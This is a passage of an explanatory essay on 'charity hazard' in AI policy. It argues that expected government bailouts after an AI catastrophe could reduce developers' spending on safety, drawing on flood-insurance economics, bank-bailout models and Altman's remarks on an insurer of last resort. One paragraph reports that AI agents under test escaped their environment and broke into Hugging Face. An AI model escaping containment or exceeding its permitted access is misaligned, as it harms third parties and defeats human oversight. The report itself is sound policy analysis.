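# Charity hazard: why governments may be expected to bail out a critical AI industry after a catastrophe

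## What charity hazard is and how the idea reached AI

Charity hazard occurs when people have less incentive to insure or take precautions because they expect free help after a disaster. Economists developed the idea mainly to explain why many people at risk of flooding don't buy flood insurance. More recently, it has entered discussions of artificial intelligence. If governments consider the AI industry too important to lose, AI companies may expect public help after a catastrophe they caused themselves, and may spend less on preventing one.

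Suppose a household on a flood plain faces a serious flood once in a hundred years on average, and the flood would do $200,000 of damage to the house. Insurance priced at the expected loss would cost $2,000 a year. But if the government paid uninsured owners half of their losses after earlier floods, and the household expects the same next time, it stands to lose only $100,000 without insurance. That averages $1,000 a year, half the cost of the policy. A nervous owner might still buy insurance for peace of mind, but it has become a poor bargain. The household also has less reason to move its boiler out of the cellar, because the government would have paid for half of the damage avoided.

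Much flood damage goes uninsured. The 1993 Mississippi flood caused $12 billion of damage, of which federal flood insurance covered less than $1 billion and private insurers about $600 million, according to *The Demand for Flood Insurance* (Browne, 2005), the insurance economist Mark Browne's testimony to the US Senate. The gap alone does not show how many owners were counting on aid, because some people underestimate the risk, find the price too high or do not know that they can buy the insurance.

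### The terms

Browne defined charity hazard as the tendency of people at risk to go without insurance, or any other way of financing a loss, because they rely on charity from others, such as friends, family or a government emergency programme. The Innsbruck economists Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, used a wider definition, which also covers people who fail to take measures that would limit the damage. The wider definition is the useful one for AI, because an AI company that skimps on testing endangers other people, whereas an uninsured house is mainly its owner's problem. The main concern with AI is therefore care, meaning the effort and money that go into making an accident less likely or less harmful.

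Charity hazard is one form of moral hazard, the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics uses the example of collision insurance for cars, which gives a driver less reason to stay at home on an icy night. Insurers limit this problem by charging risky customers more, making customers cover the first part of each loss, and sometimes refusing to pay the grossly negligent. A government that gives out aid after a flood usually does much less of this. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann describe such aid as, in effect, insurance without a premium.

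Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one causes. A factory whose tank leaks into a river owes the fishermen downstream for their lost catch, so its owners have a reason to maintain the tank. That reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the firm could pay. A haulage company with $1 million in combined assets and insurance loses the same $1 million whether its lorry does $1 million of damage or $50 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay all the damages it owes.

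When a judgment-proof firm fails, its owners still lose their shares and its lenders lose some of their money. Fear of these losses makes them somewhat more careful. The prospect of a rescue, or bailout, reduces that fear too. Here, both terms mean any public help that spares a firm, its owners or its lenders losses they would otherwise bear.

Economists call it an implicit guarantee when firms and investors expect a government rescue that no law promises. For instance, a large bank may borrow cheaply because its lenders believe the state would make sure they were repaid. People are most likely to expect a rescue when a firm seems "too big to fail", which means that its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would feel forced to keep it going. The standard example is a bank that thousands of employers use to pay wages. The explicit counterpart is a backstop, a public promise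 to cover losses above a set amount. A government can charge for a backstop and attach conditions to it, which it cannot easily do with a guarantee that it denies giving.

### From the Samaritan's dilemma to flood insurance

The idea behind charity hazard is older than the term. The American economist James Buchanan described a general version of it in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. The essay seems to have been the first to use the phrase "Samaritan's dilemma", according to a history of the essay in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago.

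Buchanan's Samaritan gives money to a man who could work. She would like him to, but he lives on the money instead. If she stopped giving, he would have to change his ways, and she could then help him on terms she liked better. Until he did, though, she would have to watch him go hungry, which is painful for her too. Buchanan thought modern people had become too "soft" to bear this, so they keep giving, and recipients have no reason to change. Economists now use the phrase "Samaritan's dilemma" mostly for the damage that help does to the recipient. Buchanan worried at least as much about the giver, who is stuck in an arrangement she dislikes but cannot bring herself to leave.

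Buchanan assumes that the Samaritan gets no pleasure from giving itself or from seeing the man better off, and gives only to change what he does. According to ProMarket's account, if she enjoyed giving enough, she would be content with the arrangement and face no dilemma, though the man would still not work. Similarly, a government that wants to keep an industry for its own reasons, such as defence or tax revenue, may rescue it without facing a dilemma, but the industry still has less incentive to take care. Charity hazard therefore depends on whether people can predict the state's help, not on whether the state is compassionate.

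Disaster aid fits Buchanan's pattern closely. In testimony to the US Senate, Van Doren (2022) said that American politicians can either pay out after each catastrophe or withhold aid, which would lead people in dangerous places to insure themselves and prepare but would make the politicians seem heartless. Withholding aid works only if politicians bind themselves in advance and hold firm when pictures of the victims appear. This is a commitment problem, because nobody believes a promise to withhold aid when breaking it will be the better choice after a disaster. According to Van Doren, Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 as a politically acceptable way out. The Mississippi figures from 25 years later show that the program only partly succeeded.

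Later researchers usually credit the term "charity hazard" to Mark Browne and Robert Hoyt's 2000 journal article *The Demand for Flood Insurance*, whose title Browne reused for the Senate testimony. The article examines what leads people to buy federal flood insurance in general, using the programme's records from 1983 to 1993. But the term does not appear in its abstract, which reports on income, price and the previous year's flood losses. Tracy Lewis and David Nickerson had already published a formal model in 1989 in which public disaster relief leads people to spend too little on insurance and protection. The flood data also did not support the idea. As Raschky and Weck-Hannemann point out, Browne and Hoyt found that more disaster aid went together with more insurance.

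So the name became attached to a study whose results contradicted the effect. The concept spread anyway, helped by events such as the European floods of 2002, after which the German and Austrian governments each paid out around half a billion euros. Economic theory always predicts that people will behave this way, but the evidence on whether they do has stayed mixed, according to *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (2017), a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW.

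### Trout's two papers on AI

Cristian Trout applied this line of thought to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The premise appears, without the term "charity hazard", in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a short paper for a workshop on law and generative AI in Vienna. Trout (2024) wrote that some harms from AI may be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Governments have handled such losses before by acting as insurer of last resort, the party that pays for losses nobody else can cover, as the United States has done for terrorism and nuclear power. A government carries these risks even if it hasn't agreed to, because it cannot credibly promise to let a critical sector fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. Trout concluded that the state should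 at least charge AI developers for the cover.

According to a footnote in the same paper, the government would be judgment-proof too in a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. An expected rescue can affect behaviour only if a state will be left to carry it out, so charity hazard concerns disasters too large for a company to pay for but small enough for a government to survive. That range is wide. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, while the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion.

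The term "charity hazard" entered the discussion of AI with Trout (2025), a law article titled *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The article mainly examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout starts with what distorts a firm's incentives before it buys insurance, because without such a distortion an insurer has nothing to correct. Charity hazard is one of seven distortions Trout lists, along with others such as judgment-proofness, competitive pressure and overconfidence. Trout defines it as arising when the prospect of a government bailout or subsidy "caps downside risk". In the case of AI, Trout adds, this would take a disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government considers critical.

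Trout also distinguishes charity hazard from judgment-proofness, which is easily confused with it. Judgment-proofness comes from insolvency and limits what victims can recover through the courts, whereas even a solvent company can benefit from charity. Suppose an AI agent knocks out a regional power grid, and the government pays for emergency generators and hospital care without billing the developer. The developer has passed those costs on to taxpayers, although most people wouldn't call this a bailout. Cheap public loans or generous government contracts meant to help the industry recover would also count as charity.

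Unlike a flooded household, an AI developer might well have caused the catastrophe, so the public may be far less willing to help. Trout acknowledges this difference and calls for research into how often governments give such help when somebody is clearly responsible, mentioning the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 as a case where help seems to have been quite limited. The article does not estimate how large the effect is in AI, and Trout does not seem to regard charity hazard as the main problem. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives five reasons why AI companies have too little incentive to take care, and the expectation of a bailout is not among them.

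Trout has a professional interest in the subject as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and offers cover against it. Trout says that the company did not fund the research and that the work was complete before the job began. The money came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The interest matters most for the article's recommendation that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout's position does not wholly favour the company, however, since Trout finds government intervention hard to justify for the smaller product accidents that such start-ups now cover. The account of charity hazard draws on economics that others worked out decades earlier, and a reader can judge it without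 relying on Trout's neutrality.

### A catastrophe and a crash

People who talk about an AI bailout often mean public support for AI companies whose investments have lost their value, rather than a rescue after a catastrophe. Trout lists a large enough catastrophe and a collapse in investor confidence as separate ways for an AI company to become insolvent, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

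A crash happens when companies have borrowed and built for revenue that never comes. The losses fall first on shareholders, lenders and suppliers, who chose to do business with those companies. If they expect a rescue, the industry will probably borrow too much and build too many data centres. A catastrophe mainly hurts people who never agreed to take the risk, and who may have a legal claim against the company that caused it. If that company expects a rescue, it has less reason to test its models and hold back the dangerous ones. A government could sensibly help after one of these events and refuse after the other.

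What follows is about rescues after a catastrophe, though a catastrophe and a financial crash could happen together. A bad enough accident might frighten investors away from the whole industry, and a company already weakened by a crash would have less money to pay the victims of an accident. If a government propped up AI companies through a crash, it would also show how much it was willing to pay to keep them, and their managers would presumably remember that when deciding how much to spend on safety.

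## Why a refusal to rescue is hard to believe, and how that lowers spending on safety

A government that wants AI developers to take care could announce that it will not rescue any developer that causes a catastrophe. But it would actually decide whether to rescue the developer only after the catastrophe. Economists treat such situations as games and solve them backwards, starting from the last decision, because people who act early try to predict what others will do later.

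### The government moves last

First the government announces that there will be no rescue. The developer then chooses how much to spend on safety. If a catastrophe follows and threatens to bring down the industry, the government decides whether to keep its word.

Letting the industry fail causes damage D, for instance because hospitals and banks lose software they depend on. A rescue costs C in public money, plus R, the cost to the government of breaking its promise not to rescue the industry. The government will rescue the industry if D > C + R. As an invented example, suppose D is $400bn, C is $150bn and R is $50bn. Refusing costs $400bn and rescuing costs $200bn, so the government rescues the industry.

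The harm from the catastrophe doesn't affect the government's choice between rescuing the developer and refusing, because neither option can undo it. The threat to refuse was meant to make the developer careful, but by this stage the developer has already spent whatever it was going to spend on safety, so its care doesn't affect the choice either.

The developer can make the same calculation in advance, so it ignores the announcement and decides how much care to take assuming it will be rescued. With these numbers, it would believe the government only if breaking the promise cost more than $250bn, or if the industry's failure did less than $200bn of damage.

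Part of R is embarrassment, but the larger part is probably that other firms would take the next refusal less seriously. A government that faced a ruinous AI accident every few years would have to give that a lot of weight. If such accidents are rare, the ministers making the decision may be long out of office before the next one, and R is likely to seem small compared with the immediate damage.

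The problem also arises outside disasters. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott proved that a policymaker who always takes the best action in the circumstances can end up with a worse result than one who follows a fixed rule. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what each action will do.

Their simplest case has two periods. In the first, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. In the second, the government takes those actions as given and chooses the best policy from there, ignoring how people's expectations of that policy have already affected what they did. This approach gives the best overall plan only if people's earlier actions did not depend on the later policy, or if those actions made no difference to society. A developer's care plainly makes a difference to society, so the open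 question for AI is how much that care depends on the expected rescue.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build, but where houses, once built, are worth protecting with dams. People would live elsewhere if they knew that the government would never build the dams. But they know it will build them if there are enough houses, so they build there. This happens even though the government takes full account of the future each time it decides, because it cannot make its successors carry out an earlier threat to withhold the dams.

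The government could solve the flood plain problem by banning the houses, which makes the threat to refuse relief unnecessary, or by binding itself to carry out that threat. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as an example of a rule that fixes the response in advance. But the same legislature can usually repeal such a rule after the flood.

The expectation of a rescue matters even if people are not certain of it. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some ability to predict how policymakers will react. A developer cannot know D, C or R exactly, so it might estimate the chance of a rescue at, say, 80%.

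### From an expected rescue to less care

A simple model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how expecting a rescue affects a firm's spending on care. The firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm from an accident. The firm instead minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the loss it would bear itself.

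Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is p(x) = p0·e^(-kx), where x is the developer's spending on care in billions of dollars, p0 is the chance if it spends nothing, and k measures how effective the spending is. With the invented values p0 = 5% and k = 0.5, each additional $1.4bn spent on care halves the remaining risk.

The developer keeps spending until another dollar of care would save it only a dollar of expected loss. This happens when k·p0·L·e^(-kx) = 1, so its chosen level of care is

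x = ln(k·p0·L) / k

and the remaining risk is 1/(kL). If the developer stands to lose half as much, the risk doubles.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1,000bn of harm, and the developer has assets of $200bn and, for now, no debts. The developer expects an 80% chance of a rescue that would save half of its owners' value. On average, the rescue would save them 40% of $200bn, or $80bn, so their expected loss from a catastrophe would be $120bn.

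| Loss the developer counts (L) | Care per year | Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn: the full harm | $6.4bn | 0.2% | $2bn |
| $200bn: all its assets | $3.2bn | 1% | $10bn |
| $120bn: its assets, allowing for a rescue | $2.2bn | about 1.7% | about $17bn |

Judgment-proofness causes the fall in spending on care from $6.4bn to $3.2bn, which would happen even if nobody expected a bailout. Charity hazard causes only the further fall from $3.2bn to $2.2bn. This second cut is much smaller, but it adds almost as much expected harm, about $7bn a year compared with $8bn from the first, because an extra billion dollars buys more safety when a developer is spending little.

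The charity hazard disappears if the rescue saves nothing for the owners. They then stand to lose all $200bn whether or not the government steps in, so they spend $3.2bn on safety even if they are certain of a rescue. If governments could carry out such a rescue, they could keep every data centre running under new owners without weakening the old owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

A generous enough rescue removes the incentive to spend on care completely. With these numbers, a developer with $40bn or less at stake spends nothing on care, and a guaranteed rescue that saved four-fifths of the owners' value would reduce the amount at stake to $40bn. Shavell proved more generally that firms with few enough assets take no care when they are liable for every accident they cause.

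On the same numbers, a government would want to refuse a rescue beforehand and provide one afterwards. If everyone believed the refusal, the country would spend $3.2bn a year on care and face a 1% chance of losing $1,400bn, which includes the harm from the catastrophe and $400bn of damage from the industry's failure. The expected total is about $17bn a year. If the developer sees an 80% chance of rescue, spending on care falls to $2.2bn and the chance of catastrophe rises to 1.7%. The loss is then smaller, at $1,200bn, because the government will probably pay $150bn to avoid the $400bn of damage. But the expected total rises to about $22bn a year, before counting the cost of a broken promise.

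This result depends on the size of D. If D is above roughly $1,150bn, a refusal that developers believe becomes the more expensive plan, because the rare catastrophe that still happens would be so much worse without a rescue. An industry could in principle be so important that its government should not commit to refusing a rescue, and should use other means to make developers take care.

### What the simple model leaves out

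An expected rescue distorts the decision whether to take a risk at all, as well as how much care to take. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice. Suppose the release would bring in $1.5bn of profit and carry a 1% chance of the $1,000bn catastrophe. The expected harm is $10bn, so the developer should hold the model back. It would do so if it stood to lose $200bn, because its own expected loss of $2bn would exceed the profit. If it stood to lose only $120bn, its expected loss would fall to $1.2bn and the release would become profitable.

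An expected rescue also makes insurance a worse bargain. Shavell points out that if a firm with $30,000 of assets insures itself against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne, so the firm may sensibly go uninsured. Expecting a rescue increases the share of the premium that buys the firm nothing, which is the original flood-insurance problem on a larger scale.

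The table is based on strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that judgment-proofness is less of a problem under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability. But an expected rescue can suddenly remove this advantage.

Suppose a larger developer has $400bn of assets and the law requires it to spend $6.4bn on care. If it falls short, the best it can do is spend $4.6bn and accept an expected loss of $2bn. That totals $6.6bn, so it prefers to meet the standard. If its owners have the same 80% chance of keeping half their value, however, falling short costs only $5.6bn, and the developer cuts its spending on care to $3.6bn. The example also assumes that a court could determine the proper level of care, which would be hard while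 the technology's safety methods are still changing.

A more serious omission from the table is future profits. Owners of a ruined firm lose these as well as its present assets, a point Trout takes from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. The owners of a promising AI company may have far more to lose than its balance sheet suggests, and may take more care than the table implies. But a rescue that leaves them in charge lets them keep the prospect of those profits.

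In Evans and Gilpatric's model, however, a struggling firm that is more likely to go bankrupt from poor profits than from an accident takes even less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict, because spending on care makes ordinary bankruptcy more likely. For a start-up losing billions, this effect may matter more than any hope of a rescue.

Limited assets may also encourage care. Victims cannot claim money that a firm has already spent on precautions, so if the firm expects an accident to take everything it has, part of that spending costs it nothing. Trout accepts this logic but notes that the effect weakens as accidents become less likely, so it does little to encourage precautions against rare catastrophes.

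### Other ways that help reaches a developer

The prospect of a rescue can make a firm less careful even if its owners would get nothing, because the rescue may still protect its lenders. Lenders who could lose their money have reason to check how the firm manages its risks and to charge it more interest if it seems careless, long before any accident. They have less reason to do so if they expect the government to repay them.

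Suppose owners provide $150bn of the developer's $200bn and lenders provide the other $50bn. The lenders can see how much care the developer takes, and they expect an 80% chance that a rescue after a catastrophe would wipe out the owners but repay the lenders in full. This reduces the lenders' expected loss in a catastrophe from $50bn to $10bn, so they charge less interest. The developer then behaves as if $160bn were at stake and spends $2.8bn on care. The risk of a catastrophe is 1.25%, compared with 1% if the lenders had shared the loss.

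Banks are the best-known example. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) found that riskier US financial firms generally paid more to borrow between 1990 and 2012, but that this did not hold for the largest ones. In testimony to the US Senate, Anginer (2014) estimated that the largest institutions' borrowing costs were lower by about 0.3 percentage points a year on average, which was worth some $30bn annually to them. Acharya and colleagues found no such pattern outside finance. Bond investors in that period therefore do not seem to have expected the government to rescue every giant company, and whether they would expect it to rescue AI developers is a separate question.

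The state may also pay for the emergency response and for relief to victims. This reduces spending on safety mainly when the developer could have paid for the harm itself. If an accident does $100bn of harm and the government absorbs $40bn without billing the developer, the developer stands to lose $60bn instead of $100bn, and in the example its spending on safety drops from $1.8bn to $0.8bn. In the $1,000bn catastrophe, the government could pay victims $300bn and the developer would still owe far more than it has. Its owners would lose everything with or without the relief, so the relief would not change how much they spend on safety.

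A firm benefits even from help it later repays, because it did not need to keep its own emergency crews or cash ready. Trout makes this point about the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, where the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

Cheap public loans and government contracts work more slowly. They help a developer recover sooner, which protects the future profits that its owners would otherwise fear losing. They are also easy to defend as industrial or defence policy. A government could technically keep a promise of "no bailouts" while buying so much from a damaged developer that its owners recovered nearly all their losses.

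### Failing together

In the flood-plain example, a household relies on its neighbours because nobody builds a dam for one house. Firms are in a similar position, which gives them a reason to take the same risks as one another.

In a hypothetical industry of five equal developers, the damage D is $400bn if all five fail, and rescuing them costs $150bn, or $30bn each. If only one fails, the others can take on its customers, staff and data centres, so the damage might be only $60bn. Rescuing it would cost $80bn, including $50bn for the broken promise. The government would therefore let one developer fail but rescue all five if they failed together.

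The best-known model of this problem, from *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), has two banks that can invest in the same industry or in different ones. If one bank fails, the other buys it, because it can run the failed bank's business better than outsiders could. If both fail, only outsiders have the money to buy them. The regulator then compares the cost of raising public money at short notice with the value lost by selling both banks to outsiders who would run them badly, and it may do better to rescue both.

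Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If their risks are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time, so a bank that fails usually fails alone. If they invest in the same industry and always fail together, a bank in trouble is much more likely to be rescued. But a bank that copies the other gives up its 9% chance of being the only survivor, able to buy its rival cheaply. Copying is better only if the rescue is worth more than the chance to make that purchase.

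The regulator can influence that choice by taking a large share of any bank it rescues, which makes rescues less attractive. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this works only up to a point, because owners left with too small a share of the profits have little reason to run the bank well and may use it for their own benefit. Past that point, only a threat to close both banks would stop them from copying each other, and the regulator would not want to carry out that threat.

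A bank's size also affects whether it gains by copying other banks. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's version with one large and one small bank, the small bank wants to copy the large one, because it could not afford to buy the large bank if that failed alone, and it will be rescued if both fail. The large bank would rather be different, because the regulator will rescue it in any case and it can buy the small bank if that fails alone. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that smaller American banks followed 24 large ones into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of the early 1980s. Governments also seem to behave roughly as the theory assumes. In a study of bank failures in emerging markets during the 1990s, quoted in Wenkemann's *Too Many to Fail* (2018), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found that governments were less likely to close or take over a bank when other banks were weak too.

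Farhi and Tirole reached a similar conclusion in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), without relying on one bank buying another. In their model, banks decide how much to depend on short-term loans, which are profitable but dangerous in a crisis. The central bank can help them by cutting interest rates for the whole economy. Some of the harm this does, such as damaging the central bank's credibility and encouraging bad investments elsewhere, is the same however many banks need help. Cutting rates is therefore worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble.

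A cautious bank then gives up profit in good years, and in bad years gains little from a rescue that mostly helps its rivals. Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". When one bank takes more risk, risk becomes more attractive to the others, and banks that can choose how similar their risks are make them as similar as possible. Breaking large banks into smaller ones does not help in this model, because the government responds to the total amount of trouble and the small banks would all take the same risks.

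Neither paper deals with accidents that injure bystanders, so the argument applies only partly to AI. It fits best if developers take the same risks, for example by using the same training method or by dropping the same slow safety test because their rivals did. If the method had a catastrophic flaw, the government might have to choose between rescuing all of them and losing the industry. A developer that had paid for a safer method would have fallen behind before the flaw emerged. As with small banks, the pressure to copy might be strongest on smaller developers, which could not afford to buy a leading developer that failed.

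But developers might also fail together because one company's catastrophe scares customers and investors away from all of them. The government would then be more likely to rescue the industry, but no developer could have improved its chances of rescue by copying the others, because they would all collapse whatever they did. The government might also be able to identify the company at fault and let it fail while saving the rest. If developers expected that, the one most likely to cause a catastrophe would have little to gain from the industry's importance.

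### If the state does not survive

A government cannot bail out a developer after a catastrophe that destroys the state, so a developer that considered only such a catastrophe would treat all $200bn of its assets as at risk. Its owners could also lose their lives, a loss the model does not include.

In practice a developer cannot choose how careful to be about each kind of catastrophe separately. If one in ten of the catastrophes it might cause would destroy the state, the chance of a rescue falls only from 80% to 72% and the amount at stake rises from $120bn to $128bn, so the developer is hardly more careful. Trout expects that, where the two kinds of risk are linked, work to prevent survivable disasters would also make human extinction less likely. If so, a developer that neglects this work because it expects a rescue also raises the risk of a catastrophe that leaves no state to rescue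 it.

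## The case that governments would rescue the AI industry

People who think an AI developer could expect a rescue argue mostly from how much the country would lose if the government refused. After a catastrophe, the government would already be dealing with the casualties, the damage and a frightened public. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces also relied on the industry that caused it, refusing to rescue that industry would start a second emergency. On this view, ministers' earlier promises hardly matter, because the public carries the risk anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen has called the state's role as insurer of last resort for AI "inevitable".

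Trout names two conditions that are necessary for charity hazard in the AI industry, and allows that there may be others. First, the catastrophic risks of advanced AI must be large enough to trigger an emergency government response. Second, the industry must appear so critical to the wider economy or to national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up after such a shock. Meeting both conditions would not prove that charity hazard exists, because developers would also have to expect the rescue, and it would have to leave something for their owners or lenders.

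The second condition, the industry's importance, matters for help aimed at the company itself, such as a loan to keep it open. Trout also counts treating the injured and restarting the power grid as charity, but a government would presumably do both even if the company at fault made nothing that anyone needed.

### A catastrophe large enough

Trout regards the first condition as "certainly satisfied" until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn of. One group of threats involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially where a criminal uses AI to build or obtain them. The other involves AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents could cause mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure if a criminal directed them or if law-abiding people lost control of them.

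Trout's "certainly" refers to how large such a disaster could be, not how likely it is. The argument holds even if the disaster is rare, because an expected rescue still reduces what the developer stands to lose from it.

A government would find it easier to justify a rescue after some of these disasters than after others. If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, ministers could blame the terrorists and help the developer without seeming to reward carelessness. That would be much harder if the developer had lost control of its own agents.

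An emergency might also leave the AI industry's business intact. A pathogen could kill thousands of people while every data centre kept running and every customer kept paying. The main threat to the developer might then be lawsuits, which the government could reduce by compensating the victims itself and limiting what they could claim in court, as Congress did for the airlines after September 2001. In other cases, customers and investors might leave, or the authorities might order a developer to switch off the model that brings in most of its revenue. The rescue would then have to be much larger, because compensating the victims would not replace the lost revenue.

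In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in fell far short of Trout's threshold, and OpenAI did not need public money to survive it. The federal government responded with a task force and a voluntary agreement under which outside auditors assess the safety of AI systems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. California later sued OpenAI over this and other incidents and warned of possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An attack of that kind could meet the first condition. The Hugging Face incident makes one of Trout's routes to disaster more believable, since a law-abiding company lost control of its agents, but it does not show whether a government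 would rescue an AI company.

### An industry too important to lose

Trout is less sure of the second condition, saying only that it seems increasingly likely to hold. Trout's evidence is that administrations of both American parties have come to treat AI as critical to the economy and national security. Companies can also influence this condition, since it depends on how important the industry appears. Trout expects many commentators to say that the industry has successfully lobbied the government on this point. A developer that persuades ministers it is indispensable gains goodwill and contracts, and may also improve its chance of being rescued later.

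People making the economic case usually cite how much of America's recent growth came from building AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Those categories include much besides AI. Furman also noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

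Even with those allowances, a government would have reason to fear a recession if the industry collapsed. But investment figures measure what companies spend on data centres and software, and are a poor guide to what would happen if the models stopped working. A country could spend heavily on data centres that no hospital yet relied on, or come to rely on a model that cost comparatively little to build. The damage D in the earlier example includes both the lost investment and the lost service, but the growth figures include only the investment.

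The government depends more directly on the leading developers in computer security. Their newest models can find software weaknesses on a large scale, which helps both attackers and defenders. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described a group meant to help AI developers and providers of essential services share the weaknesses they find and avoid duplicating work. In June 2026, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to create it.

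This dependence could increase after a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents shut down part of the power grid. Engineers would need to find other weaknesses the agents might exploit, and a handful of AI companies would probably own the best tools for doing so. The agents' developer might know more than anyone else about how to stop them. The government would then be deciding whether to let the company fail when it most needed the company's help. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a rescue, though it only supports keeping the engineers and models at work, which the government might be able to do under new owners.

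The armed forces are also customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. With four suppliers, the military could more easily do without any one of them, so its reliance on AI is a better argument for rescuing several failing developers than for rescuing one.

Many American officials also see AI as a race with China. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reported that after the agent hacks, Trump and his officials repeatedly cited fear of Chinese dominance as a reason for fewer rules. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* quotes Trump telling a technology conference in September 2026 that the country had to be careful but "that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry". He also called data centres "the oil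 of the next 20, 25 years".

A president who won't slow the AI industry down for fear of falling behind China would presumably be reluctant to let it shut down. The remarks were about regulation, however, and someone who opposes government interference in companies might also oppose rescuing them. Competition with China is also a better reason to save the industry than to save a single company, because a failed company's staff and computers could go to an American rival.

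### Altman and Cowen on the insurer of last resort

Charity hazard depends on what developers expect governments to do, so developers' own statements matter more than an outsider's forecast. Tyler Cowen raised the question with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the 17 October 2025 *Conversations with Tyler* interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people are nervous about them, even if the plants are quite safe, and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too.

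Altman replied that once something becomes big enough, the federal government is more or less its insurer of last resort, whether or not this is written down. He mentioned past financial crises and insurance company failures. He thought the government would end up in that role for AI too, given the economic impact he expected AI to have. But he did not expect it to write insurance policies for AI in the way he thought it perhaps did for nuclear power.

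Cowen said he worried that the government would become the insurer of *first* resort. Altman did not want that either, and a little later said, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

Cowen's account of nuclear power was somewhat out of date. American nuclear operators buy private insurance, and Trout notes that the government phased out its promise to cover their liabilities and had them share large losses among themselves instead. The government stepped back from the role that Cowen feared it would take on in AI, partly because it was concerned about charity hazard.

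Altman and Cowen seemed to object to government control of an ordinary business service, which is a reasonable objection. But Altman was in effect describing an implicit government guarantee, which he preferred to an explicit one that might require his company to pay a premium and accept inspections.

It is less clear what Altman expected the guarantee to cover. Cowen had asked about insurance against accidents, but Altman based his answer on the size of AI's economic impact and gave financial examples. He may have been thinking partly of a financial crash, which was also the subject of a public dispute the following month over a federal "backstop" for AI investment. He also did not say whether the government would protect OpenAI's shareholders or only its customers and the victims of an accident. The interview shows that the head of a leading developer expected the state to step in, but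 it does not show that OpenAI took less care as a result.

### Public stakes in the industry

Cowen also asked Altman how OpenAI planned for a government that was becoming a shareholder in private companies. In August 2025 the United States had agreed to take a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9bn, most of it from grants it had already awarded the company. Altman said he could imagine the government becoming more involved in AI companies and having "some strong opinions" about them, though he thought companies should do this work themselves. In June 2026 there were talks on public equity in AI companies.

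If the government owns part of a developer, it loses money when the developer fails. This loss alone would change few decisions. A 10% stake in a developer worth $200bn would add at most $20bn to the $400bn cost of refusing a rescue in the earlier example. The political effect could be larger, because ministers who had praised the investment would have to explain why it was now worthless, and the public might expect them to protect it. But as a shareholder, the government could also demand more spending on safety before anything goes wrong.

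If the government buys shares in a company while it is healthy, it has a reason to rescue the company later. Taking shares in exchange for a rescue, however, makes the rescue less attractive to the existing owners.

A government can also involve itself in a company it owns no part of. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, after reports about his personal conduct. The company reinstated him less than two weeks later. NPR reported that Trump claimed credit for his return and that the board cited input from the US government in saying it posed no risk to national security. This suggests that the White House cares who runs the industry's most important supplier. It is weak evidence about rescues, because Nvidia was not in financial trouble and received no public money.

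### Help that nobody calls a bailout

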